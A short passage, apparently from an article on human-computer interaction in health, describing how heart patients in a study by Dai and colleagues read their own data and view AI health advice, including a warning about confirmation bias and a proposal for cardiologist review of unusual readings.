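People with a long illness may be closer to the physicians here, since they often have their own idea of what a reading means. P2, a heart patient in the study by Dai and colleagues, said, "I can explain the data for myself." The patients in that study generally put bodily sensations before numbers. P3 usually saw a doctor about an abnormal reading only if it lasted for days and she felt symptoms of a slow heartbeat.

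These patients talked about AI after seeing two examples, a general health assistant from the World Health Organization and a prototype that interprets heart patients' data. P6 would treat an AI's advice as one input to a decision and ignore it if it didn't apply to him. P1 feared that an AI that "does not know you well enough" would get things wrong. The patients sound more cautious than the students who used Guardian Angel, but most of what they said about AI was hypothetical. The students had received advice about their own bodies for four days, and one of them, P18, had started doing daily exercises that the chatbot recommended.

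Experience can mislead people too. A patient who is sure what caused a symptom may accept a chatbot's explanation because it agrees with them. Dai and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias and recommend involving medical experts in any such system. P4, who did not want to look at his data often, had a similar idea. He imagined a system that would send unusual readings to his cardiologist and then report back to him. The cardiologist could catch a convincing but wrong explanation before it reached P4, if they had time to read the messages.
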